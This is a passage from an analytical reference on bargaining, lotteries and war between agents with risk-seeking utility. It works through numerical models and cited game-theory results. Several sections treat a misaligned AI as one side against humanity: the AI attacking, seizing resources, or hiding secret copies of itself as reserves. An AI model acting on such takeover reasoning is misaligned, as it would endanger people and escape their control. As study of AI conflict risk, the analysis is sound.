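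Fixed shares are easier to enforce than a lottery. If two risk-neutral sides settle on 0.4 and 0.6, each still prefers its share to war the next day, as long as their relative strength does not change. A lottery appeals to convex agents because it leaves one side with nothing, which also makes it hard to enforce. To stop the first side from fighting after losing the lottery, the winner would have to leave it 45 per cent of the prize if its exponent is 2 and 72 per cent if its exponent is 5.

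The result of a war is easier to enforce than the result of a lottery if the war destroys the loser's ability to fight on, because a coin flip leaves the loser's forces intact. But Leventoğlu and Slantchev observe that wars very rarely end with one side totally obliterated, and they complain that the theory of commitment problems doesn't explain how fighting solves these problems without such destruction. If defeated states often accept terms while they could still resist, something other than destruction must be holding them to the result. That is mildly encouraging for lotteries between states, but less so for lotteries between agents that place no value on surviving with a small share.

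### Disarming before the draw

The sides could try to make resistance pointless by disarming first. In the running example, the loser accepts the result only if its chance of winning a war is no more than 0.2, the cost of fighting. Disarming equally doesn't achieve this. If each side destroys half its weapons, their relative strength may stay the same, leaving their chances at 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, if every war ends in victory for one side, their chances add up to 1, so they cannot both be 0.2 or less.

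The draw must therefore change the balance of power. For example, both sides could place their weapons in a vault that opens only for the winner of the lottery. But if the second side disarms first, the first side becomes certain to win a war, which is then worth 0.8 to it, so it will reject any lottery that gives the second side more than a 0.2 chance. The second side can get 0.4 by fighting now, so it will refuse to disarm first.

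Powell shows that, in general, peace breaks down in this way when what one side could secure by fighting rises, within a single period, by more than the surplus from avoiding war. Here it would rise by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8, while the surplus is 0.4, the total cost of the war. Disarming in small matched steps keeps each shift smaller than the surplus, but the vault still needs a guard that neither side can overpower or bribe.

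### Outside enforcers

Courts can enforce an arbitration award between firms, but great powers have no court above them, and an AI strong enough to fight humanity wouldn't either. Even if an enforcer existed, it could not deter the loser of a lottery by threatening to confiscate resources, because the loser would have none left. It would have to help the winner enough to reduce the loser's chance of victory to 0.2, or make fighting less attractive to the loser in some other way.

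Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers whether the United States and China could together build such an enforcer, an impartial military force run by AI systems whose goal is to uphold the agreement. In the past, any force strong enough to police great powers would have been worth capturing. Forethought thinks AI systems might avoid this problem if the two countries designed them jointly and could check that nobody had tampered with them. Forethought is unsure whether leaders would trust anything so unfamiliar.

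Forethought considers a different bargain from a lottery, in which two risk-averse powers agree to share future resources whatever happens, before either knows which will come out ahead. The one that later gains a decisive advantage is then tempted to keep everything. Under a lottery, the side tempted to break the agreement is the one that lost the draw, which may be the weaker or the stronger. If the stronger side loses, the enforcer has to defeat the most powerful party in the dispute.

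### Commitments between agents that can inspect each other

AI agents might be able to make promises that people and states cannot. In Clifton's example, two countries hold a lottery for a holy site, and the loser has no reason to give way without a prior commitment. AGIs could let a rival examine copies of them until the rival understood their commitments. They could also jointly build a successor system whose goal is to carry out the treaty, and hand control to it before the draw.

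Clifton cites a result in game theory that supports the idea. If agents have full information, can make binding conditional promises and can randomize jointly, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Randomization matters as much as the promises, and Clifton's list of the causes of costly conflict includes the case in which the prize is indivisible and the agents cannot randomize.

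But AI systems could become capable of starting a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design a successor. An agent that takes time to make itself transparent might fall behind a rival that doesn't, and some systems may be too complex for anyone to verify. Clifton adds that partial progress could make things worse, since more credible commitments might encourage agents to make more threats. Two agents could even bind themselves to incompatible demands, such as a 0.5 and a 0.7 chance of winning the lottery, and then be unable to back down.

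Forethought suggests another device, in which each side gives an AI system the means to damage that side's own assets and instructs it to do so if the side breaks the agreement. In the running example, the second side would accept losing the lottery if breaking the agreement took a further 0.4 from it. However, the rival must be able to confirm that the device will go off. An agent that has lost everything has no assets left to damage, so the device would have to destroy the means of fighting or spoil the prize.

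### Fair draws

Both sides must also trust the randomness, which is the easiest requirement to meet. Each can choose a secret number and publish a coded version that commits it to that number without revealing it. They then reveal the numbers and add them together, and the last two digits of the total decide the winner. If the first side wins on 00 to 39, its chance of winning is 0.4. Neither side can steer the result unless it can break the other's code.

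Whoever reveals second sees the result first and can refuse to continue. The sides can solve this by counting a refusal as a loss, but someone then has to enforce that rule. Good cryptography prevents a rigged draw, but it doesn't give the loser a reason to accept the result.

### A gradual lottery

The following example, constructed for this reference, shows how a lottery might enforce itself. The two sides hold a long series of small draws instead of staking everything on one. Each draw is a fair coin flip, and the loser transfers a small stake δ to the winner. The stakes include the resources each side would use to fight, so the winner of each draw also gains power. The series continues until one side has everything.

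Suppose a side's chance of winning a war always equals its current stake x. Because every flip is fair, its chance of eventually winning the whole prize through the gradual lottery is also x. The lottery therefore gives the sides in the running example the same overall odds as a single draw, 0.4 and 0.6.

The difference is what happens after a loss. If the losing side hands over δ, its chance of winning everything falls to x − δ. If it refuses and fights, its expected payoff is x − c, where c is the cost of war. It complies as long as δ is no larger than c. The risk exponent again doesn't affect this, if each side cares only about the final result.

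| Size of each step | Value to the first side of complying after one loss | Value of fighting instead | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 96 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2,400 |

Smaller steps make compliance safer, but the number of draws rises with the square of the reduction in step size. Both sides must stay armed in the meantime, which has its own dangers. Powell shows that a state may prefer war to peace if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union might push the United States into war or dictatorship, even though he apparently believed deterrence would work.

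Fearon's 1996 paper describes a similar procedure without randomness. Two states divide territory, and the land each holds determines its chance of winning a future war. In each period, one state proposes a new division and the other accepts or fights. Fearon proves that if power changes smoothly with territory and neither state is risk-seeking, they never fight, even though any land a state gives up makes its rival stronger. The proposing state takes as much land as it can without making war worthwhile for the other.

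If a state's chance of victory equals its share of the land, the proposing state takes a slice of size c(1 − β)² in each period, where c is its rival's cost of war and β is the weight the rival puts on the next period relative to the current one. If β is 0.9 and war costs the rival as much as one period's enjoyment of all the land, the proposing state gains 1 per cent of the territory in each period until its rival disappears. If the land had no effect on military strength, the proposing state could take 10 per cent at once.

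Fearon's procedure fixes the eventual winner in advance. The state that will lose accepts this partly because it can enjoy its remaining land in the meantime, but an agent with convex utility gets little from a shrinking share. Fearon notes that his proof requires the two sides' utilities to add up to at least 1 at every division. With exponents of 2, they add up to only 0.5 at an even split. The gradual lottery compensates for this shortfall by giving the losing side a chance to win everything back.

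### What breaks the gradual lottery

If striking first gives an advantage, the loser of a draw will accept only smaller steps. Suppose a surprise attack raises a side's chance of winning by f. Fighting after a lost draw is then worth x + f − c, where c is the cost of fighting, so the loser complies only if the step size δ plus f is at most c. With a cost of 0.2 and a first-strike advantage of 0.15, steps can be at most 0.05. If the advantage exceeds 0.2, no step is small enough, and each side would rather attack than begin the lottery.

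Powell finds a similar limit for fixed divisions between risk-neutral states. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize and f is the first-strike advantage, no division deters both sides when 2f(1 − d) > d. At d = 0.2, this happens when the first-strike advantage is above one eighth. He attributes this to a shift in power, because a state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

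Hidden reserves have the same effect. A side with secret forces that add 0.15 to its chance of winning will accept small losses and revolt over larger ones, and its opponent can't tell in advance where the limit is. Forethought considers this a serious weakness of any agreement that relies on a balance between two powers, because the technologies needed for a decisive advantage may be easy to build secretly. For an AI, such reserves might be copies of itself on computers that nobody knows about.

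The procedure also fails if a side's power doesn't change with its stake. Suppose the first side keeps a 0.4 chance of winning a war however much it has lost, perhaps because its strength lies in skills it cannot hand over. War is then always worth 0.2 to it, so it won't let its stake fall below 0.2. The second side likewise won't let its stake fall below 0.4. The first side's stake can therefore move only between 0.2 and 0.6, and neither side ever gets everything.

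A lottery can also fail when a side's chance of winning a war depends only partly on its stake. Fearon describes military technology as favouring defence when extra territory has little effect on the odds of victory. In his model, the two states then settle into a stable balance, whereas technology that favours offence lets the stronger state gradually absorb the weaker one. The conditions that keep a division of territory stable also prevent sides with convex utility from finishing a lottery, which has to end with one side holding everything. For example, if a side's chance of winning is 0.25 plus half its stake, then at a stake of 0.2 its expected payoff from fighting is 0.15. Losing another 0.1 in the lottery would leave it with only 0.1, so it fights.

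Sudden jumps in power are another problem. Fearon's example is a river or mountain range that gives a large military advantage to whoever controls both sides. In his model, even a small jump can cause war if the states care enough about the future. Powell shows that this depends on the losses from war becoming negligible over a long enough period. If war permanently destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump has to be at least a quarter to guarantee a war. In a conflict involving AI, a data centre or a set of security credentials could have a similar effect, and a single step in the lottery could not safely include either.

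The last few draws are difficult even without these complications. Once a side's stake falls to 0.2, war is worth nothing to it, so the stronger side could cancel the remaining draws and demand the rest. A side that expects this will fight earlier. At a stake of 0.25 with steps of 0.05, losing a draw would in effect leave it with nothing, while fighting is worth 0.05. Smaller steps reduce this temptation but don't remove it. The gradual lottery therefore still needs some outside commitment, though a much weaker one than a single draw needs, since the loser of a single draw could gain 0.2 or 0.4 by fighting.

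The calculation also assumes that a side that fights and loses ends up worse off than if it had given up the prize without fighting. If war only damages the prize, a side with almost nothing left has no reason to surrender its last holdings peacefully, since any chance of winning is better than none.

### When humanity is one of the sides

Suppose that the first side in the running example is an AI and the second is humanity. A lottery that the AI wins with probability 0.4 avoids the damage of a war but leaves humanity just as likely to lose. If the AI won, people would have to hand over everything, including the means to resist, and would depend on the AI's goodwill for their survival. If the lottery were a single draw, they would have to do this while they still had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war.

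Probably no one could make that promise. A government that lost the draw would have to persuade its army and its citizens to surrender without a fight, and a later government might refuse. If nineteenth-century Europe would not accept alternating kings, people would probably object even more strongly to a coin flip for control of the planet. An AI that understood this would doubt that humanity would honour a loss, so it might prefer to attack at once. Making the AI honour a loss seems easier if it runs on computers that people control, because they could shut it down. But the AI would then have little reason to believe that they would honour its victory.

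People might also agree too early. Forethought worries that they could later recognize even voluntary deals about the distant future as badly reasoned, regardless of how the gamble turned out. It compares such deals to contracts that the law does not let children sign. It suggests safeguards such as limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10 per cent of their future resources, and cancelling agreements that later prove to have been unwise when made.

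Neither safeguard fits easily with a lottery meant to satisfy a convex agent. For an agent that starts with nothing and has a utility exponent of 5, a tenth of the prize has one hundred-thousandth of the utility of the whole prize. A right to cancel would give the loser an excuse to refuse the result, which the commitment is supposed to prevent.

Even a lottery that humanity is very unlikely to lose becomes dangerous if repeated. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything may seem better than giving up 40 per cent of the world for certain. But if ten AI systems appear one after another and each is given a lottery at those odds, the chance that humanity loses at least one is nearly 10 per cent. After a hundred lotteries, it is 63 per cent. Offering these lotteries to avoid war would also reward developers or AI systems for acquiring the power to threaten one.

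Guaranteeing humanity a minimum share, whatever the result of the draw, would make the bargain less terrible. In the running example, an AI with an exponent of 5 would accept a 0.4 chance of getting 87 per cent of the prize, because this is worth as much to it as war. Humanity could therefore keep about 13 per cent even if it lost. With an exponent of 10, the guaranteed share falls to about 7 per cent, and an AI with a winner-take-all goal would not accept any guaranteed share for humanity. The guarantee also depends on the AI keeping its word after it has won, when an AI with an exponent of 5 could double its utility by seizing the remaining 13 per cent.

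## The view that threats and fixed shares still work in some cases

In the running example, fixed shares failed because both sides had a risk exponent of 2. The calculation also treated the harm from war as a flat loss of utility rather than as damage to the prize, and it kept each side's share the same whatever happened later. Changing any of these assumptions can allow deals that both sides prefer to war and that don't need a random draw. On this intermediate view, convexity narrows the range of deals both sides would accept but often doesn't eliminate it.

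### When only one side is convex

*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* gives each side its own utility exponent, so one side can have convex utility while the other does not. If only the first side's utility is convex, that side still demands at least 0.2^(1/ρ), but the second side, being risk-neutral or risk-averse, concedes more than it would with convex utility.

| First side's exponent | Shares for the first side that both prefer to war, if the second side is risk-neutral | The same, if the second side's exponent is 1/2 |
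|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| 5 | none | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| 10 | none | none |

The range closes at an exponent of about 1.77 when both sides have convex utility, about 3.15 when the opponent is risk-neutral, and about 9.2 when the opponent is risk-averse. If Yass is right that people's utility is mostly concave, the risk-averse case is the better guide to a dispute between an AI and humanity.

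The range can withstand even more convexity if the convex side is the stronger one. With an exponent of 2, the second side would demand at least 0.63 of the prize, and a risk-neutral first side would concede up to 0.80. The range closes at an exponent of about 4.1. Convexity raises a weak side's demand proportionally more than a strong side's, because the weak side is less likely to win a war.

The remaining deals favour the side with convex utility. Dividing the prize in proportion to strength would give the first side 0.4, which is worth only 0.16 to it at an exponent of 2, so it would fight. The second side has to concede at least 0.05 more than that proportional share. This also gives agents a reason to pretend that their utility is convex. A risk-neutral agent would settle for 0.2, but it could hold out for 0.45 if it could pass for an agent with an exponent of 2.

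The second side could expose the pretence by offering a choice between a fixed share of 0.25 and a 0.24 chance of the whole prize. A risk-neutral agent would take the share, but an agent with an exponent of 2 would take the chance because it would value the share at only 0.06. Both would prefer their choice to war, but someone would have to enforce the lottery.

A fixed share can be efficient even when lotteries are available. In *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes*, Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2024) study groups of both risk-averse and risk-seeking people. In one example, the risk-seekers have the mildly convex utility 3x + x², and the group has 2 units to divide. If the risk-averse members' utility counts double, the best arrangement gives them 1.5 units for certain and leaves 0.5 for the risk-seekers. No lottery between the two types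 could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

They also prove that in any efficient arrangement, one risk-seeker gets everything that goes to the risk-seekers. For several AIs with convex utility, this suggests that people could hand over a fixed total and let the AIs gamble for it. People's own share would then be certain, as long as the losing AIs did not try to get more.

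### When war damages the prize

Suppose that two sides have equal chances of winning and the same exponent, and that war has no cost except that it destroys a fraction d of the prize. War is then worth ½(1 − d)^ρ to each side, and half of the prize is worth (½)^ρ. An even split is at least as good as war when

d ≥ 1 − 2^(1/ρ − 1).

At an exponent of 2, war has to destroy about 29 per cent of the prize before an agent prefers an even split to fighting. The figure rises to 43 per cent at an exponent of 5 and 46 per cent at an exponent of 10. It never exceeds 50 per cent, because if war destroys half of the prize, the winner gets only the half it could have had without fighting, and an agent has no reason to fight however much it likes risk.

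Damage to the prize is an unusually effective deterrent against a convex agent. If a failed attack leaves the agent with nothing, it demands a share of p^(1/ρ) × (1 − d) to keep the peace, where p is its chance of winning, ρ is its exponent and d is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. For an agent with an exponent of 5 and a 1 in 10 chance of winning, halving that chance lowers the demand only from 0.63 to 0.55, but a war that would destroy half of the prize lowers it to 0.32. Defence alone would have to cut the agent's chance of winning by a factor of 32 to achieve the same reduction. For a risk-neutral agent, halving the chance of winning lowers the demand as much as destroying half of the prize.

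The damage has to be certain, though. A device that destroys the entire prize but works only half the time destroys as much on average as one that always destroys half. But for a convex agent, the unreliable device halves the chance of a worthwhile victory, so the demand falls only to 0.55.

Peace can also increase the total to be divided. Garfinkel and Skaperdas list complementarities in production and consumption among the reasons rivals might prefer to settle. If two sides with utility exponents of 2 each get 41 per cent more out of their half by trading with each other, an even split is as good for them as an even chance of winning everything without that trade.

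Thompson (2025) applies related economic ideas to a misaligned superintelligence that wants to acquire resources. In Thompson's model, such a system refrains from taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions. One reason is that it has a stake in what people will produce in the future. Even without a long-term stake in people, it has a reason to trade with them instead of stealing, because they can withhold future output.

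For a convex agent, this protection depends on how much of the prize people produce. Suppose an AI with an exponent of 2 has an even chance of winning a war, already has half of the prize, and would lose only human output by fighting. Human output would have to make up at least 29 per cent of the prize to deter the AI. If machines take over more of the economy, that share will fall and the deterrent will weaken.

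Destruction also takes a smaller share of the prize if the winner keeps it for a long time. In a model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), open conflict destroys part of the current period's resources, but the victor controls the rest and has a strategic advantage in every later period. If a war destroys half of one year's output and nine normal years follow, the winner loses only 5 per cent of the ten-year total.

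The amount of damage is also not fixed in advance. *The Costs of Conflict* criticizes models in which war destroys the same fraction of the prize however heavily the sides arm, which implies that a fist fight does as much damage as a tank battle. An attacker can also choose methods that spare what it wants. An AI that wanted power stations and data centres would avoid bombing them, so a defender who wanted to deter it with their loss would have to threaten to destroy them itself.

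### Wanting all of it and wanting to control what is left

Whether that threat works on an agent with a winner-take-all goal depends on what the agent wants all of. It might need the entire original prize, for example because its project uses every unit, or it might only want control over every rival, regardless of how much is left to control.

| What the agent wants | Value of victory if war destroys nothing | If it destroys 1% | If it destroys half |
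|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, with exponent 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| The whole original prize | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Control over whatever remains | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that needs the whole original prize gains nothing from a victory that destroys even 1 per cent of it, and nothing from peace with a partial share, so it is indifferent between the two. A small inducement, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the whole prize peacefully, would make it choose peace. The agent that wants control, by contrast, attacks at any chance of success above zero, whether or not war would ruin the prize. Only a threat that would destroy the agent too, or leave it unable to control anything, gives it a reason to hold back.

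These two agents might look the same before a war, since both would refuse every fixed share. A defender who mistook the second for the first would prepare to destroy part of the prize, but this would not deter the second agent.

In a talk for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Wiblin draws on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge to make a similar distinction about wars between civilizations that each occupy a galaxy. Attackers would have to send weapons across millions of light years, while defenders could scatter their habitats and push incoming projectiles off course with lasers. An attacker would almost certainly use up more resources than it could gain, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by not attacking. The exception is an attacker that values the other civilization's destruction for its own sake.

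This is reassuring about convex agents only if even a successful conquest would use up more resources than it gains. Suppose an agent owns one galaxy and can use up half of it in an attack that has a 30 per cent chance of capturing another. It would end up with 0.8 galaxies on average, so a risk-neutral agent would not attack. An agent with an exponent of 5 would, because it values 1.5 galaxies more than seven times as much as one. But if the attack used up 1.2 galaxies' worth of resources, even a victory would leave the agent with less than it started with, and no exponent would make the attack worthwhile.

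### Why threatening the prize is dangerous

A defender who threatens to destroy the prize also puts its own share at risk, and it may have more to lose than the agent. Suppose a convex agent with an exponent of 5 holds 0.3 of the prize and a risk-averse defender with an exponent of 1/2 holds 0.7. The agent would accept up to a 99.8 per cent risk of total destruction to get the rest of the prize, while the defender would accept at most a 16 per cent risk to get the agent's share. The defender is therefore at a severe disadvantage in a contest over who will back down first.

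States face a similar asymmetry over satellites. The Taipei Times (2026) notes that the United States and its allies depend most heavily on space, while more of Russia's economy could keep functioning without it. The United States therefore has a strong interest in preserving space, but Russia might attack satellites to avoid defeat on Earth. It might do so because it has less to lose rather than because it likes risk.

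Carrying out the threat may also be against the defenders' interests once an attack has happened. If the attacker would leave people something to live on, destroying the prize would take that away too, so the attacker may doubt that the defenders would do it. The threat is most believable when the attacker would leave people nothing.

An automatic device would remove the doubt, but also the chance to correct a false alarm. If the device had a 1 per cent chance of going off by accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in 50 years would be about 40 per cent. Conceding a larger share could easily be safer.

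### Thresholds below the whole

An agent with a threshold goal needs a set amount of resources and has no use for more. If two such agents each need 40 per cent of the prize, both can have everything they want. Any split that gives each of them at least 40 per cent leaves neither with a reason to fight, even if fighting itself would do no damage.

These agents' willingness to gamble depends on whether they have reached their threshold. An agent that needs 0.4 of the prize but has only 0.39 will attack at any chance of success above zero if attacking has no other downside, so the main danger is an offer that falls slightly short. Once it has 0.4, it won't attack even with a 99 per cent chance of success, because it would be risking a goal it has already achieved. A threat of confiscation is very effective against an agent that has just enough, though it hardly matters to one with an exponent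 of 5 and half of the prize.

An agent may not know how much it needs. Suppose it thinks its threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. A share of 0.4 gives it an even chance of having enough, while a share of 0.5 guarantees that it has enough. Two such agents can still both be certain of having enough, but only if they split the prize equally.

Even if an agent always wants more resources because they could make its goal slightly safer, this gives it little reason to fight. If it already has a 99.9 per cent chance of achieving its goal and would lose that chance by losing a war, it will attack only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure to win.

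If each agent needs 60 per cent of the current prize, no division satisfies both. They might still agree to wait if the prize is growing. With growth of 3 per cent a year, it would be large enough for both in a little over six years. Waiting does not help two agents that each want a majority, because they cannot both have more than half of the prize, however large it grows.

A reader of *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests that an otherwise convex agent might have a threshold far below the whole if most of what it hopes for depends on new physics that would open up vast resources. Its best plan may then be to secure enough for research, perhaps a few galaxies, since having more would hardly improve its chance of a discovery. The reader adds that competition for the new resources would complicate this, so the peace might last only until the research succeeded.

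### Shares that depend on circumstances

A share can also vary with events that neither side controls. Yass illustrates this with two friends, Amicus and Vespasian. Amicus's utility is the square root of the amount of gold he has, and Vespasian's is the square of the amount he has. They are equally likely to be poor, with 10 gold each, or rich, with 40 each. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus 5 gold if they are poor, and Amicus will give Vespasian 5 if they are rich.

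| | Gold if poor | Gold if rich | Expected utility | Sure amount as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amicus without the pact | 10 | 40 | 4.74 | 22.5 |
| Amicus with the pact | 15 | 35 | 4.89 | 24.0 |
| Vespasian without the pact | 10 | 40 | 850 | 29.2 |
| Vespasian with the pact | 5 | 45 | 1,025 | 32.0 |

Each friend still expects 25 gold on average. The pact helps both because it moves risk from Amicus, who dislikes it, to Vespasian, who wants it. Doubling the transfer to 10 gold would help them further, raising the sure amounts to 24.7 for Amicus and 35.4 for Vespasian, but it would leave Vespasian with nothing if they were poor. A lottery for all the gold would suit Vespasian but expose Amicus to more risk.

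A comment on Yass's post proposes a similar bet on the size of the universe or the amount of resources in it. The agent with the more convex utility function would give up its share of a small universe in exchange for a larger share of a big one. Suppose the universe contains either 20 or 80 units with equal probability, people have Amicus's utility function and an AI has Vespasian's. People could take all 20 units of the small universe and 30 units of the large one, instead of half of each. This is the pact with a transfer of 10, so both sides prefer it to an even split.

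Lauzier and colleagues find that an efficient arrangement can be even more lopsided. In another version of their example, which gives the risk-seekers' utility more weight than the risk-averse members', the total varies between 0 and 2 units. If the total is 5/9 or less, the risk-averse members share all of it, and if it is larger, one risk-seeker takes everything. Agreeing to this arrangement would leave people with nothing in the universes where there was most to share.

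An agent with exponential utility might accept very little in any likely universe. If its utility doubles with each unit, it would give up a near-certain 100 units for a chance of 200 units as small as one in a thousand trillion trillion. According to the same comment, such an agent's expected utility may not be finite. If each extra unit of size makes a universe half as likely but doubles the agent's utility, every possible size adds the same amount to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit. Standard theory doesn't make clear which deal this agent would prefer.

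Both sides have to agree before they know how the uncertainty will resolve. An AI that understood cosmology better than people did could turn down the bets it expected to lose. Someone must also enforce the deal later. If the universe turned out to be small and the AI got nothing, the AI would be in the same position as the loser of a lottery.

### Trade between universes

The online essay *Even if we lose, we win* extends the idea to agents that can never meet. In acausal trade, two agents that cannot communicate each do something the other wants, because each can predict that the other will do the same. The essay suggests that an AI that had taken over one universe might trade this way with an AI that served human values in another.

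Its basic example has two people whose utility is the logarithm of their money. Each has $10, and a coin flip decides which of them gets another $10. Each has an expected utility of 2.65, but if the winner gives the loser $5, both are certain to have $15, a utility of 2.71. In the AI version, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that shares its values and a 90 per cent chance of building one that wants only paperclips. If both AIs have concave utility and can predict each other, each could devote 10 per cent of its universe to human values and 90 per cent to paperclips.

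The essay argues that an AI with convex utility would refuse the trade. Without it, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of a whole universe and a 10 per cent chance of nothing, which is the riskiest possible way to receive an average of 0.9. If the AI's utility is the square of its share, this gamble is worth 0.9 to it, whereas a certain 0.9 is worth only 0.81.

This argument holds the AI's average resources fixed, but people who are risk-averse enough can offer it a larger average share to give up the gamble. Suppose people have an exponent of 1/2 and the AI gets 96 per cent of every universe instead of all of nine universes in ten. The trade raises the AI's expected utility from 0.9 to 0.92. It also raises people's from 0.1 to 0.2, because they get 4 per cent of every universe instead of all of one in ten. With the same gamble and the same exponent for people, some trade can help both sides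 as long as the AI's exponent is below about 10.5. If people were risk-neutral, no such trade could help both them and an AI with strictly convex utility.

Yass objects to a different assumption, that the AI cares only about resources in its own universe. If its utility is convex in the total held by all its counterparts, with each universe weighted by its probability, it can gain from trade. Such an AI doesn't care how a given total is spread across universes, so it would accept 91 per cent of every universe instead of everything in nine universes out of ten. People would keep 9 per cent of each universe, which would raise their expected utility from 0.1 to 0.3.

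For some goals, gains in separate universes do not add together. *Acausal trade* gives the example of an agent that wants the largest possible network in which every node knows the name of every other node. A second network in an unreachable universe could not connect to the first, so building it would not help the agent. Someone in the same universe could still trade with the agent by adding nodes to its network. Goals that depend on the total number of some object are much easier to serve from another universe, because each additional copy counts wherever it is.

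Commenters on *Even if we lose, we win* doubt that the trade would happen even between concave agents. An AI might use a decision theory that gives it no reason to keep such a bargain. Others warn that more sophisticated agents might exploit less sophisticated ones, for instance by committing to their demands first. The essay also acknowledges that the 10 per cent figure could be wrong. If researchers in nearly every universe tried the same flawed plan, an AI looking back might conclude that humanity's chance had been far smaller, and that even a solar system would be too much to give in return.

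## Which goals make utility convex

An agent's attitude to gambles over resources depends on what it could achieve with them. A simple check for convexity is to set the utility of nothing at 0 and of the whole prize at 1, then see whether half the prize is worth less than 0.5. If it is, the agent would rather have an even chance of everything than half for certain. An agent that already holds half would attack if its chance of victory were higher than the utility of that half, provided that a failed attack would leave it with nothing.

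### Ambition and indivisibility

Forethought calls an AI ambitious if it assigns high utility to large quantities of resources, but such an AI need not have convex utility. Forethought's paperclip-maximizing AI always wants more paperclips, yet it is risk-neutral if each one takes the same amount of resources to make. An agent whose utility is the square root of its resources also always wants more, even though its utility is concave.

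Salamon's *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique* considers an AI whose utility is the number of copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If a trillionth of the universe has room for n copies, the AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10 per cent chance of everything. If n copies would fill the universe, it prefers the gamble. The AI is only risk-neutral in the second case, even though its choice looks reckless, because it would take a sure 11 per cent of the universe over the gamble. An agent with a risk exponent of 2 would need a sure 32 per cent to give up the gamble.

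Indivisibility is a property of the prize, so even a very cautious agent can face it. Two heirs cannot cut a painting in half, but a risk-averse heir would accept money in place of an even chance of getting the painting. An agent with convex utility refuses a partial share even when the prize can be divided.

Several kinds of goal do make an agent risk-seeking, some for every share of the prize and others over only part of the range.

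| Goal | Utility of a share x | Utility of half the prize | Where the agent is risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | x | 0.50 | nowhere |
| The whole prize | 0 below 1 | 0 | everywhere |
| At least 0.6 of the prize | 0 below 0.6, then 1 | 0 | below 0.6 |
| Output after a fixed cost of 0.3 | (x − 0.3)/0.7 above 0.3 | 0.29 | in gambles that cross 0.3 |
| Links among up to 1,000 nodes | n(n − 1)/999,000 | 0.25 | everywhere |
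| The product of three inputs | x³ | 0.125 | everywhere |
| That rivals never make a certain thing | e^(−5(1 − x)) | 0.08 | everywhere |
| More than a single rival has | 0 up to one half, then 1 | 0 | up to one half |
| The largest number that 64 bits can store | about 2^(64x − 64) | 0.0000000002 | everywhere |

### Thresholds and S-shaped curves

An AI that wants to send one probe to another galaxy might need 60 per cent of the available energy for the launch. Like any agent with a threshold goal, it gambles until it has enough and is cautious afterwards. If the launch needs all the energy, the goal is winner-take-all, and there is no range above the threshold in which the AI is cautious. The power function x^ρ approaches this case as ρ grows.

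Even a small interest in partial success changes a winner-take-all agent's behaviour. Suppose a tenth of its utility rises steadily with its share of the prize and the other nine tenths comes only from winning the whole prize. Half the prize is then worth 5 per cent as much as the whole, so an agent holding half attacks its rivals only if its chance of winning exceeds 5 per cent. Without the interest in partial success, it would attack if it had any chance of winning.

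Few real goals switch from worthless to complete at an exact point. If the agent is unsure where its threshold lies, or if near misses have some value, its utility curve is S-shaped, with a convex lower part and a concave upper part. A convenient example is

U(x) = 3x² − 2x³,

which is convex up to a share of one half and concave from there on.

A straight line, or chord, between two points on the curve shows which gambles this agent takes. Each point on the chord gives the expected utility of a gamble between the two ends. Where the curve runs below the chord, the agent prefers the gamble to a sure share equal to the gamble's average. The chord from 0 to 0.75 of the prize is tangent to the curve at its upper end and lies above it everywhere in between. For example, a sure share of 0.3 has a utility of 0.22, while a 40 per cent chance of 0.75 has the same average share but an expected utility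 of 0.34.

The agent therefore gambles over a wider range of shares than the convex part of the curve covers. At a share of 0.6 it refuses an even bet between 0.55 and 0.65, because the curve is concave there. But it would exchange its 0.6 for an 80 per cent chance of 0.75 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. A developer who offered it only small bets at that share would wrongly conclude that it was cautious.

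In a war for the whole prize, a larger share makes this agent much less willing to attack. With a quarter of the prize, it attacks when its chance of winning exceeds 16 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a risk-neutral agent. With three quarters, it attacks only when its chance exceeds 84 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a risk-neutral agent. Goemans and Fey's insecure leaders behave the same way.

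The other side also gives up less in a lottery with an agent whose utility is S-shaped than with one whose utility is convex throughout, because the winner needn't take everything. An agent with S-shaped utility and a 40 per cent chance of winning a war would accept a 47 per cent chance of three quarters of the prize instead of fighting. The other side would give up 0.36 of the prize on average, and would keep a quarter even if it lost the draw.

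Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage's *The Utility Analysis of Choices involving Risk* (1948) is the classic use of a utility curve with both concave and convex parts. Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology*, calls it seminal. Friedman and Savage wanted to explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. People lose money on average on both, even though insurance reduces their risk and a lottery ticket adds to it. Their curve is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at the top. A worker might insure a house because losing it would mean poverty, and buy a ticket because only a big win would lift the family into a higher social class.

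Four years later, Harry Markowitz objected that the curve has paradoxical implications, for example that people with the highest incomes would never take risks. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* offers another guess, that human utility is convex at first, then concave, and then linear once personal needs give way to altruism. If the shape is this uncertain for humans, a single exponent is unlikely to describe an AI's utility at every scale.

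### Large fixed costs

Some projects produce nothing until the agent has paid for a factory, a launch system or a laboratory. If the fixed cost is a fraction F of the prize and output rises steadily after that, an agent with a chance p of winning everything demands a share of

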